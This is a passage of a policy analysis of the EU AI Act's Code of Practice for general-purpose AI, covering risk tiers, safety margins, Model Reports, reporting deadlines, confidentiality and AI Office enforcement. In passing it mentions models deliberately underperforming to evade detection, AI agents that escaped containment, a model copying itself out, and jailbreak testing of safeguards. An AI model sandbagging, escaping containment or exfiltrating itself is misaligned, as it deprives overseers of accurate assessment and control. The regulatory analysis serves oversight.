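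Part of the difficulty comes from the nature of cyber risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that attackers and defenders use the same skills, and that today's advanced capability may become tomorrow's routine defence. A tier may therefore no longer make sense two years after the company wrote it.

OpenAI's summary sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right scientifically, but Measure 4.1 makes no such exception for a specified risk. Unless the full Framework contains tiers for manipulation, OpenAI appears to fall short of the Code on this point.

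Measure 1.1 also requires the Framework to outline the mitigations the company would need at each tier. In METR's template, a company that plans to develop a model in the cyber tier first secures the weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before offering the model to outsiders, it verifies the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber capabilities.

The company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than any it has reached, and explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It needs this estimate because some safeguards take months to build. Signatories have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A combined forecast would make it easy to spot a company that expects to reach a higher tier much later than the others do, but it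 would not correct a mistake they all share.

### From an estimate to a decision

Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. The company then applies its criteria with a safety margin, which must allow for the possibilities that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment understated the risk, and that the safeguards fail. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

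OpenAI has applied a margin by treating models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Martino Lena describes another example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, where OpenAI counted refusals as successes in tests of dangerous abilities because a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. Lena calls this a choice about which error to prefer. Both practices err towards overstating what the model can do, as a margin should, but neither allows for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected.

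Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding. These include withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding mitigations, and repeating the assessment.

The determination covers overall risk as well as each risk separately, but the Code offers no method for adding up the separate risks. The total can be much higher than any one of them. If a company accepted just under one disaster every ten years for each of the four specified risks, it would accept almost one every two and a half years overall.

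The Code also does not specify whether a model's benefits can offset its risks. A company might argue that a model that helps attackers find software flaws helps defenders even more. The company could include this benefit in its estimate of harm, since better defence prevents attacks, but it would have a harder time justifying a higher risk of cyberattack because the model is also good at medicine.

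### What the Model Report must contain

Measure 7.2 requires a "detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether external evaluators, governments or other outsiders influenced the decision.

The most useful requirement may be that the company state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, that is a ground for updating the report, so a vague condition is of little use. Martino Lena recounts that when Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor, OpenAI released the model anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. For a commitment like that to work as a condition, the company has to specify how it measures monitorability and how large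 a loss would count.

The report's comparison between the model with its safeguards and the fully elicited model shows how much of the case for release depends on those safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a similar order, in which the company assesses the inherent risk, mitigates it, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept it.

Measure 7.3, point 2 requires the company to describe all the safety mitigations it has implemented, how they meet the requirements of Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the company releases the model. For example, a filter on the company's own servers can be a strong safeguard for a model that people reach only through those servers, but it does not protect a model with downloadable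 weights, because users can run the model without the filter.

Appendix 3.3 requires the company to test its safeguards, including against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and fine-tuning that removes the safeguards. The tests must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough its tests must be. A company that argues its model is too weak to be dangerous could therefore do much less safeguard testing than one that relies on a filter.

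Under Measure 7.3, point 3, the company must cover security separately, because someone who steals the model's weights can run it without most of its safeguards. The company must define which attackers it intends to keep out, describe its protections, and explain how they stop those attackers. The attackers must at least include insiders and hostile groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A company that expects state hackers to target it must include them too, although the required list does not name them.

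The Code lists specific protections, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every copy. A company that deviates from the list must justify its alternative. These requirements don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has two cyber tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it can solve half of a set of hacking challenges that each take an expert eight hours, and the higher tier if it can solve half of a set that each take 40 hours. The company releases a model at the lower tier only if its safeguards keep the expected number of attacks causing over €1 billion in damage below one every ten years. It does not release models at the higher tier.

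The version with the fewest safeguards solves 124 of the 200 eight-hour challenges, or 62%, so it has reached the lower tier. It solves 9 of the 60 longer ones, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends to about 26%. The company adds a margin of 15 percentage points to that upper bound, because outsiders with better tools have raised its earlier models' scores by up to that much. The total of 41% is still short of the higher tier.

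The company's main safeguard is a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Red-teamers got 12 of 1,000 such requests past it, a failure rate of 1.2%. The company uses the upper end of the confidence interval, 2.1%. It closes an account after three blocked requests and believes its identity checks limit each group of attackers to two accounts, so a group has six attempts. If the attempts are independent, the group's chance of getting at least one request through is 1 − (1 − 0.021)^6, or about 12%. For simplicity, we assume that one success gives the group all the help it needs.

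The company's risk model assumes that 20 groups a year will try, and that one in 100 groups with the model's full help would cause damage on that scale. Without safeguards, this gives 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 attacks a year, twice the limit. With safeguards, it gives 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024. Attackers got past the safeguards on earlier models up to three times as often as tests had predicted, so the company multiplies the result by three. The final estimate of 0.072 attacks a year is below the limit, so the company releases the model.

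The same arithmetic shows what would overturn the decision:

| Change after release | Chance that a group gets through | Expected attacks a year, with the margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.072 |
| Each group can open three accounts | 17% | 0.104 |
| The filter's failure rate is 4% | 22% | 0.130 |
| Someone publishes a reliable way past the filter | 100% | 0.2 |

In the last row every group gets through, so the margin has nothing left to cover. The result would be the same if the weights leaked online.

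The company could therefore list four conditions in its Model Report: evidence that attackers are opening a third account, an upper estimate of the failure rate above 3%, a public method that defeats the filter, and a result of 14 or more on the 60 longer challenges, which would put the higher tier within the margin. These conditions are specific enough for an official to check, and they show that the case for release depends heavily on the identity checks, which a report about the filter alone might barely mention.

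The weakest figures are the 20 groups and the one-in-100 chance of success, because no test of the model produced them. With 28 groups instead of 20, the estimate would exceed the limit. An official would probably learn more by asking where these two numbers came from than by asking for another thousand test attacks on the filter.

A company could avoid such questions by giving its estimate in words, calling the risk "unlikely" and the impact "high". There is a fair argument for this, since precise figures can make guesses look like measurements. But even a rough numerical estimate lets someone else change an assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds.

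### Who answers for the decision

Under Commitment 8, a Signatory must divide responsibility for systemic risk among people and bodies within the company, and describe the division in its Framework. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities:

- oversight of the company's risk management as a whole;
- ownership, which means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents;
- support and monitoring, which includes conducting risk assessments;
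- assurance, which means advising the board, or another suitable independent body, on whether the company's risk management is adequate.

The Measure describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient. A board committee or independent body has oversight, and the executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and must not also run research or products. An internal audit function, or its equivalent, supports whoever provides assurance. A company can organise itself differently if it shows that its arrangement is clear and suitable.

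This separation is sensible because a head of product who wants to launch a model is badly placed to judge whether it is too dangerous. But the Code does not give the chief risk officer a veto. A chief executive could overrule the officer and release the model, provided the company had determined that the risks were acceptable. Measure 7.2 requires the company to describe how it made the decision, and an honest description would have to mention the disagreement.

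At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that inform the justification for release. The public summary does not identify who holds the other three responsibilities.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8, especially Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the provisions, compares them with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and derives a detailed checklist and a set of priorities. The checklist is not law, but a company whose arrangements differ greatly from it should expect questions, because the Commission department that published it includes the AI Office.

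Measure 8.2 also requires that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires the developer to promote a healthy risk culture. Possible signs of such a culture include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company not punishing employees who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

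### Companies set their own criteria

The obvious objection to this procedure is that a company can pass a test it wrote itself. The invented company accepted a billion-euro attack once every ten years. If it had chosen once every 100 years, the same model with the same results would have failed by a factor of seven. Nothing in the Code makes either figure right or wrong, and the people who would suffer from an attack have no say in the choice.

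Martino Lena argues that providers also have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that companies' biological tests are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version of the framework, calls it an improvement overall but concludes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

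The choice of baseline can make a rising risk look constant. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. If every company compares its new model with those already on the market, each can truthfully report a small increase while total risk keeps growing. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one in its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, where it compares the help a model provides with the help available from 2021 tools.

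CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose their own level of risk but argues that defining the criteria beforehand stops them from adjusting it just before a release. This does constrain companies, but only loosely, because a company can confirm its first Framework as late as two weeks before release, when it may already know the test results. It can also revise the Framework later, as long as it records how and why in a changelog. If a company raised a tier just after a model reached it, the changelog would look bad, but the Code does not prohibit the change.

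A company must justify its criteria for acceptable risk to a regulator. Measure 4.1 requires it to explain how using them ensures that the risks are acceptable, and the AI Office can ask for more. Saying that the risk is acceptable because it meets the criteria would be circular, so the company needs an independent reason for the limit, such as the level of risk that regulators tolerate in aviation or nuclear power, or evidence of what the public would accept.

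That gives the AI Office a good basis for challenging poor reasoning, but a weaker one for challenging a well-argued limit that it considers too high. It would have to show that the mitigations were inadequate under Article 55 of the Act, which sets no limit either. Its case would be strongest against a company that accepted, say, ten times as much risk as its competitors did from a similar model. Comparing companies would not help if all the leading ones chose similarly generous limits.

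## When are the documents due, and who may read them?

The deadlines matter because the AI Office can question a company's reasoning only after receiving it. Most deadlines in the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter count from the day a company places its model on the market. A hypothetical example shows how they relate to each other.

Suppose a Signatory has trained a model with just under 10^25 operations. On Monday 4 January 2027, its engineers calculate that the planned reinforcement learning will push the total over the threshold. The company has never had a model with systemic risk, and it wants to release this one on Monday 1 March.

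| Date | What happens | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | The company notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 February | Last day to confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier |
| 22 February | Last day to send the Framework, if the company confirmed it on 15 February | Five business days after confirmation |
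| 1 March | The company releases the model and sends the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 March | Last day for the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | 15 business days after release |
| 1 September | Updated Model Report due | Every six months for the company's most capable models |
| 1 March 2028 | Last day for the first regular review of the Framework | Every 12 months from release |
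| 1 March 2037 | The company may discard its documentation | Ten years after release |

The European Commission's *Article 52* page requires notification "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two Framework deadlines coincide here only because the company notified exactly six weeks before release. A company that plans a training run far above the threshold knows much sooner that it will cross it. If it knew on 5 October 2026 and notified two weeks later, it would have to confirm its Framework by 16 November, 15 weeks before the same release date.

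A Framework or Model Report is "confirmed" once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The five days for sending a Framework therefore start when the responsible board or committee approves it, which may be weeks after the text is finished.

### A report at launch, not an application for approval

The company does not need an answer from the AI Office before it releases the model. It can send several hundred pages on the morning of 1 March and release the model to the public that afternoon. If the Office does not reply afterwards, that is not approval, because the Code has no approval step.

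The Office is unlikely to be completely surprised, because it has the notification and, in this case, has had the Framework for a week. It also talks to companies informally. According to the European Commission's FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office has received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025. But none of this guarantees that officials see a particular model's test results before its users do.

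The company can have until 22 March to send the full report only if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report covers why the company considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and any material changes to the risk landscape. It can leave out the evaluation results, the sample outputs, the account of the safeguards and the outside testers' reports. Officials could therefore have the company's conclusion for three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

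The delay matters more when a company publishes the model's weights. If officials find a serious fault in the report, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw access, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. The Code applies the same deadline to both kinds of release.

Prior approval would give officials time to read the documents, but it would require many more officials. In a statement published with the European Commission's chapter in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting already wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff just to supervise the existing duties. Prior approval would also make the Office partly responsible for every model it approved.

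### What triggers an earlier update

The company cannot always wait until 1 September to revise its report. Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The examples include:

- one of the conditions that the company listed as invalidating its case has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for instance through more training or more computation per answer;
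- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research has cast doubt on the company's tests or produced much better ones.

The deadline depends on whether the company made the change itself. If it decides to let the model control a user's computer, and this undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before offering the feature. If a researcher publishes a way around the model's safeguards, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after finding out. The Code gives no figures, but this could mean days for a method that anyone can copy, or longer for a subtle flaw in a benchmark.

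The company has five business days after confirming an update to send it to the Office, so the new feature could be in use for a week before the Office receives the report. As with the original report, the Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company sends an interim version.

An update may require new evaluations, including by outsiders, because it is based on a full assessment. The company can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, but the remaining work gives it a reason to conclude that a change was not "material". Officials will not find a change in the changelog that comes with each update if the company considered it too small to report.

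The six-monthly update guards against this. The company can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Popular models rarely go six months without further training or new tools, so the first exception should seldom apply to a flagship model. The Code does not fix when the six months start, so if the full report arrived on 22 March, the company might try to count from that date.

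### Similarly safe models and small companies

Appendix 2 reduces the duties for a model that adds little to the risks of an earlier one. Suppose the company releases a smaller, cheaper model in October 2027. It can use the March model for comparison, as a "safe reference model", if it assessed the March model fully and found the risks acceptable, the AI Office has that model's Model Report, and there is no other good reason to doubt its safety. The company must also know the reference model well. Under the Code, a company is presumed to know its own models well enough. To use another developer's model, it must have everything required for a full assessment of that model, including the weights.

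The October model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the model scores no higher than the March model on lightweight, state-of-the-art tests of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

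The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison, but it can release the model without outside testing and skip the six-monthly updates and the published summary of the report.

The comparison is made separately for each risk. For example, a small model trained heavily on computer code might be no more persuasive than its predecessor but considerably better at hacking. The company would then need outside testers for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

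If the March model later loses its status, for example because attackers defeat its safeguards, the company has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. That is a long time, since the October model may share the weakness. But if the company has reasonable grounds to think it does, the ordinary rule also applies, and the company has to update the October model's report within a reasonable time.

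Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as reference models even though nobody assessed them under the Code. This matters less every month, because a model no more capable than those of mid-2025 is now far behind the leading ones. A greater concern is that several "minor" increases could add up to a large one if each new model could use the previous one as its reference. Officials could refuse a reference model that had relied on the lighter treatment, because one released after July 2025 must itself have completed the full assessment.

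Small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps, may include less detail in their Model Reports to the extent that their size and capacity require it. They can also ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations, but their deadlines are the same as those for larger companies. This relief depends on company size, although a firm with 50 employees could release a dangerous model. In response, officials can point to the Code's recitals, which make the level of detail depend on risk as well.

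### When something goes wrong

Commitment 9 of the European Commission's chapter sets fixed deadlines for Signatories to meet the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These deadlines apply unless circumstances are exceptional.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
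| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model contributed to the incident. Companies have more time to report a death than a data breach, probably because the attack behind a breach may still be spreading while officials wait for the report.

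Suppose the company learns on Friday 11 June 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's computers. It must report the breach by Wednesday 16 June. If a patient died as a result, the company has ten days, until 21 June, to report the death, but its report of the breach is still due on 16 June. The two-day limit, which would end on Sunday 13 June, applies only if the disruption is irreversible, so it would not cover an outage that engineers repair overnight, however serious.

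The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model's involvement, and the company's response and recommendations. The root-cause analysis, including the prompts and the safeguards that failed, can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, in this case by 14 July. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so by 1 October if the company resolves the incident on 2 August. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures, so the company largely controls when the 60 days begin.

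Near misses do not require a separate report. They can be a reason to update the Model Report, and a report on a related incident must mention any pattern they form. A company that stopped an attack just in time might therefore tell the Office nothing about it until the next update, even though the attack revealed the same weakness as a successful one would have.

The deadlines also depend on the provider learning of the incident. A provider that runs its own chatbot can monitor how people use it, while one that publishes its model's weights may learn of an attack from the news. The Code therefore expects Signatories to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and product builders how to report problems.

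### How long the records last

Signatories keep incident records for at least five years from the incident or from the date of the record, whichever is later. The ten-year period for keeping the technical documentation and the detailed file on tests and safeguards starts at the model's release. Since the Commission treats every version from one pre-training run as the same model, that period may start with the first version. If a company released the first version in March 2027 and a much-changed one in March 2030, it might be free to discard its file in March 2037, only seven years after the second release, though published weights can circulate for much longer.

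### Who may read what

Each group of readers gets a different part of this material.

| Reader | What they see | How they get it | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Framework, Model Report and incident reports | Automatically | National security laws may require redactions in the Model Report, and other EU laws in incident reports |
| AI Office | Technical documentation and the detailed file on tests and safeguards | On request | For items on the Model Documentation Form, anything not strictly necessary for the Office's work |
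| National authorities | Items from the Model Documentation Form | On request, through the AI Office | Precise figures, and anything not strictly necessary |
| National authorities | Incident reports | Automatically, where applicable | What other EU laws protect |
| Companies building on the model | The Annex XII information | On request | Trade secrets and intellectual property |
| Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission | What members need if the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model | Through the Commission | Depends on the Commission's request |
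| Authorised representative of a provider outside the EU | The Annex XI documentation | Automatically | No exception for trade secrets |
| Public | Summary of training content | The company publishes it | Detail beyond the official template |
| Public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | The company publishes them if necessary | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

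The AI Office sees far more of the documentation than anyone else. The national security exception could still keep important information from it, for example if US law prevented an American company from sharing the results of testing its model on classified nuclear material. The Code provides no such exception for the Framework.

National authorities supervise products, such as software that ranks job applicants. They may need information about the model inside a product, but only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers. Under the Transparency chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose. Before the July 2026 amendments, the EU AI Act's *Article 75* gave the AI Office 30 days to answer an authority that had tried and failed to get the information itself. The Code does not provide for sending Model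 Reports to these authorities.

The companies that build those products get the information listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*. It covers much of the same ground as the first section of Annex XI and adds the maximum size of inputs and outputs, but it does not list training methods, computation, energy use, evaluation results or known faults. A bank building an assistant for loan applicants would learn how much text the model can process at once, but not necessarily how often it invents facts.

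The bank has a better argument under Article 53, which entitles it to enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Signatories must provide any additional information needed for this within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional. But the bank has to know what to ask for, and the provider can still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

Unlike most readers of the documentation, the authorised representative works for the provider. *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* of the EU AI Act requires it to verify that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its other duties, and to keep a copy of the documentation available to the AI Office. The Act requires it to keep only the Annex XI file, but it would probably need to see some of the testing and risk assessment to verify that the provider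 has met its duties on systemic risk.

### Confidentiality

The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and ongoing investigations. They may request only strictly necessary information, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Code's recitals extend these protections to the Framework and the Model Report. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives trust between authorities as the reason for confidentiality. Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, since they would probably report fewer failed tests if competitors could read the reports.

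Despite the confidentiality rules, the Commission can still issue warnings, and it can share documents with regulators outside the EU under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection. The agreement must be with a "regulatory authority". This may exclude some of the most knowledgeable bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models but does not enforce regulation.

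A company's rivals could also gain indirect access to its documents. If the AI Office compares one provider's safeguards with those of others to support a fine, the others' documents may end up in the case file. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) normally lets the accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts read the file without redactions. They may not show the documents to the provider's staff or use them for anything other than the case and related proceedings. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document whose disclosure would do too much harm.

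### When the public gets a summary

Measure 10.2 requires Signatories to publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full versions and can assess the risks itself.

The rest of the Measure weakens that argument. It exempts developers from publishing a summary for a similarly safe or safer model, and this exemption would be pointless if they could normally publish nothing. Outside researchers and companies that build on a model also help find and reduce risks, which is hard to do well without knowing which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it uses. The better reading is therefore that a new flagship model needs a public summary.

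The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment at a high level, but it does not have to include test scores or sample outputs. The Measure sets no deadline, so a company could publish the summary weeks after release and argue that it was not necessary any earlier. The Code only encourages Signatories to consider publishing the Model Documentation Form.

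## What can the AI Office do with what it receives?

Most of the documentation goes only to the AI Office, so a company that does it badly has more to fear from officials than from the public. *Article 88*, as reproduced by activemind.legal, gives only the Commission the power to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. A national authority can ask the Commission to act when the authority's own tasks make this necessary, for example if it is investigating a recruitment program and suspects a problem with the model inside it.

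The Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues with providers "a first tool of choice" and may use its formal powers if these talks are not enough.

| Formal power | What the Commission needs first | How the documentation helps |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A legal basis and a purpose, but no suspicion of a breach | Gaps and vague passages suggest what to ask |
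| Evaluation to check compliance (Article 92) | Insufficient information from an Article 91 request | The gaps justify the evaluation |
| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk (Article 92) | A model with systemic risk | The company's results suggest what to test |
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93) | Necessity and appropriateness | Missing documentation can itself be the breach |
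| Order to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level | Officials can compare the company's claims with their own findings |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessity and appropriateness | The company has listed the conditions that would defeat its case for release |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the company to respond | The documents are evidence, and a false answer is a breach |

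Under the Act, only two enforcement steps depend on an earlier one: an evaluation to check compliance must follow an unsatisfactory request, and an order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation. The Commission could fine a company for having no technical documentation even if it had never tested the company's model. *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes a stricter order, in which requests, evaluations and measures escalate in sequence.

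### Complaints and alerts

The Office can monitor providers without prior evidence, including by checking whether Signatories follow the Code. It also depends on outsiders to point out problems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, a company that builds products on a model can complain about the model's provider. The company must describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the provider broke them.

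The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints in any official EU language, but not anonymous ones. The Commission promises confidentiality, though a small firm that depends on one supplier may still hesitate to complain. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings and the Commission wants to close them without a decision on fines, the complainant can comment first.

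Employees can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. Their reports could be much more useful than customers' reports for checking the documentation. A customer sees only the information meant for product builders, while an engineer may know that the company left a bad test result out of its Model Report.

Ordinary users have no direct channel for complaints about models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* covers certain AI systems and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute suggests that a user could complain to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but acknowledges that nobody has confirmed this reading in practice.

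The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the panel's rules, requires the support of a majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a 60-member panel. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

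The panel does not automatically receive Model Reports. It can ask the Commission to request information from a provider on its behalf, but it must substantiate the request and show that its work requires the information. This may be hard when the panel's concern is about something that only the provider knows. The panel has more information to support a request after a public incident. In the autumn of 2026, it contributed questions to the Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped containment.

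### Requests for information

Requesting information is the easiest formal power to use. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand the documentation that a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information necessary to assess compliance. This additional information can include much of what the standard documents omit, such as how a reward model scored answers or why the provider stopped a series of tests early.

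Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. Officials therefore have to know roughly what they are looking for, since a request for "everything about safety" would specify almost nothing. A detailed Model Report makes this much easier. If it describes three tests for cyber offence but gives results for only two, officials can request the missing results.

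The provider must answer, and although its lawyers may write the reply, the provider remains responsible if it is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. The Commission can fine the provider for such a reply even if the model and its safeguards comply with every other rule. This should discourage a provider from hiding a small fault, because a misleading account of a missed test could lead to a fine in addition to any fine for missing the test.

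The Commission has to find intent or negligence. A company that copied a wrong figure into its answer without checking it might well be negligent. A company would probably not be negligent if it reported a low score in good faith after state-of-the-art checks had failed to detect that the model was deliberately underperforming.

It is less clear whether Article 101 covers false statements in a Model Report. It applies to a provider that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted phrase could refer to any information or only to answers to a request, and signatories send Model Reports under the Code without a request. The Office can avoid the problem by formally requesting a report it already has, or by formally asking the provider to confirm the statements that matter most. Any false answer would then clearly fall under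 Article 101.

### The first requests

Sources disagree about when the Office first used this power. Mätzler says the Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, fits this date because it quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

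The AI Office sent the requests on 24 August, and Virkkunen disclosed them on 26 August. The Commission confirmed them at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The news site Forkast says the requests were sent on 29 August, which cannot be right because Euractiv had reported them on 26 August.

Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Euractiv gives the same figure for the questions on copyright. Both can be correct if the companies that received safety questions also received general ones, as Mätzler describes. The Code had 21 Signatories in September, so at least ten of the recipients had probably not signed it.

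The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Mätzler adds that the requests show that the Office expects every provider to have checked whether its model counts as general-purpose and whether it poses systemic risk, appointed a representative if it needs one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

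Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give external evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

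A Model Report should already cover the protections against theft and the evaluators' access. The Office may have wanted to check what companies had written, fill gaps, or get the same information from companies that had not signed the Code. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not sent requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company that received no request may have answered the same questions earlier.

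The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, although it may not give a false answer, and the Commission needs a formal decision to compel a reply. Euractiv describes a similar process here, with a second request before any fine for not replying. But the Act has only one kind of request and obliges the provider to answer it, so a company that ignored the first request because of its title would take a considerable risk.

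### Testing the model itself

If the information is insufficient to assess compliance, the Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Good documentation can therefore save a company from a compliance evaluation, but the Office can still investigate its model for systemic risk if officials have other reasons to think it dangerous.

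The Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings on 20 July 2026, and they entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access can cover the model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it, and can let officials inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Officials can ask for everything the provider's employees can use, and more if the evaluation needs it.

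This access is much stronger than the "adequate" access external evaluators are due under the Code. The provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off logging of what the testers do.

The Commission may have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public tender, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. The provider may object that an expert lacks independence or expertise, but the objection does not by itself stop the evaluation. It can lead the Commission to end the expert's appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the claim.

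The invented company with two cyber tiers shows how a test could build on the documentation. In its Model Report, the company stated that its model solved 9 of 60 long hacking challenges, and that solving 14 or more would invalidate its case for release. Suppose the Office's experts fine-tune the model, give it better tools and get it to solve 21 of the same 60. That result exceeds the company's own threshold, so the experts would not have to argue about how much hacking ability is too much. They would also have good evidence that the company's elicitation fell short of the state of the art.

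### Ordering changes, and taking a model off the market

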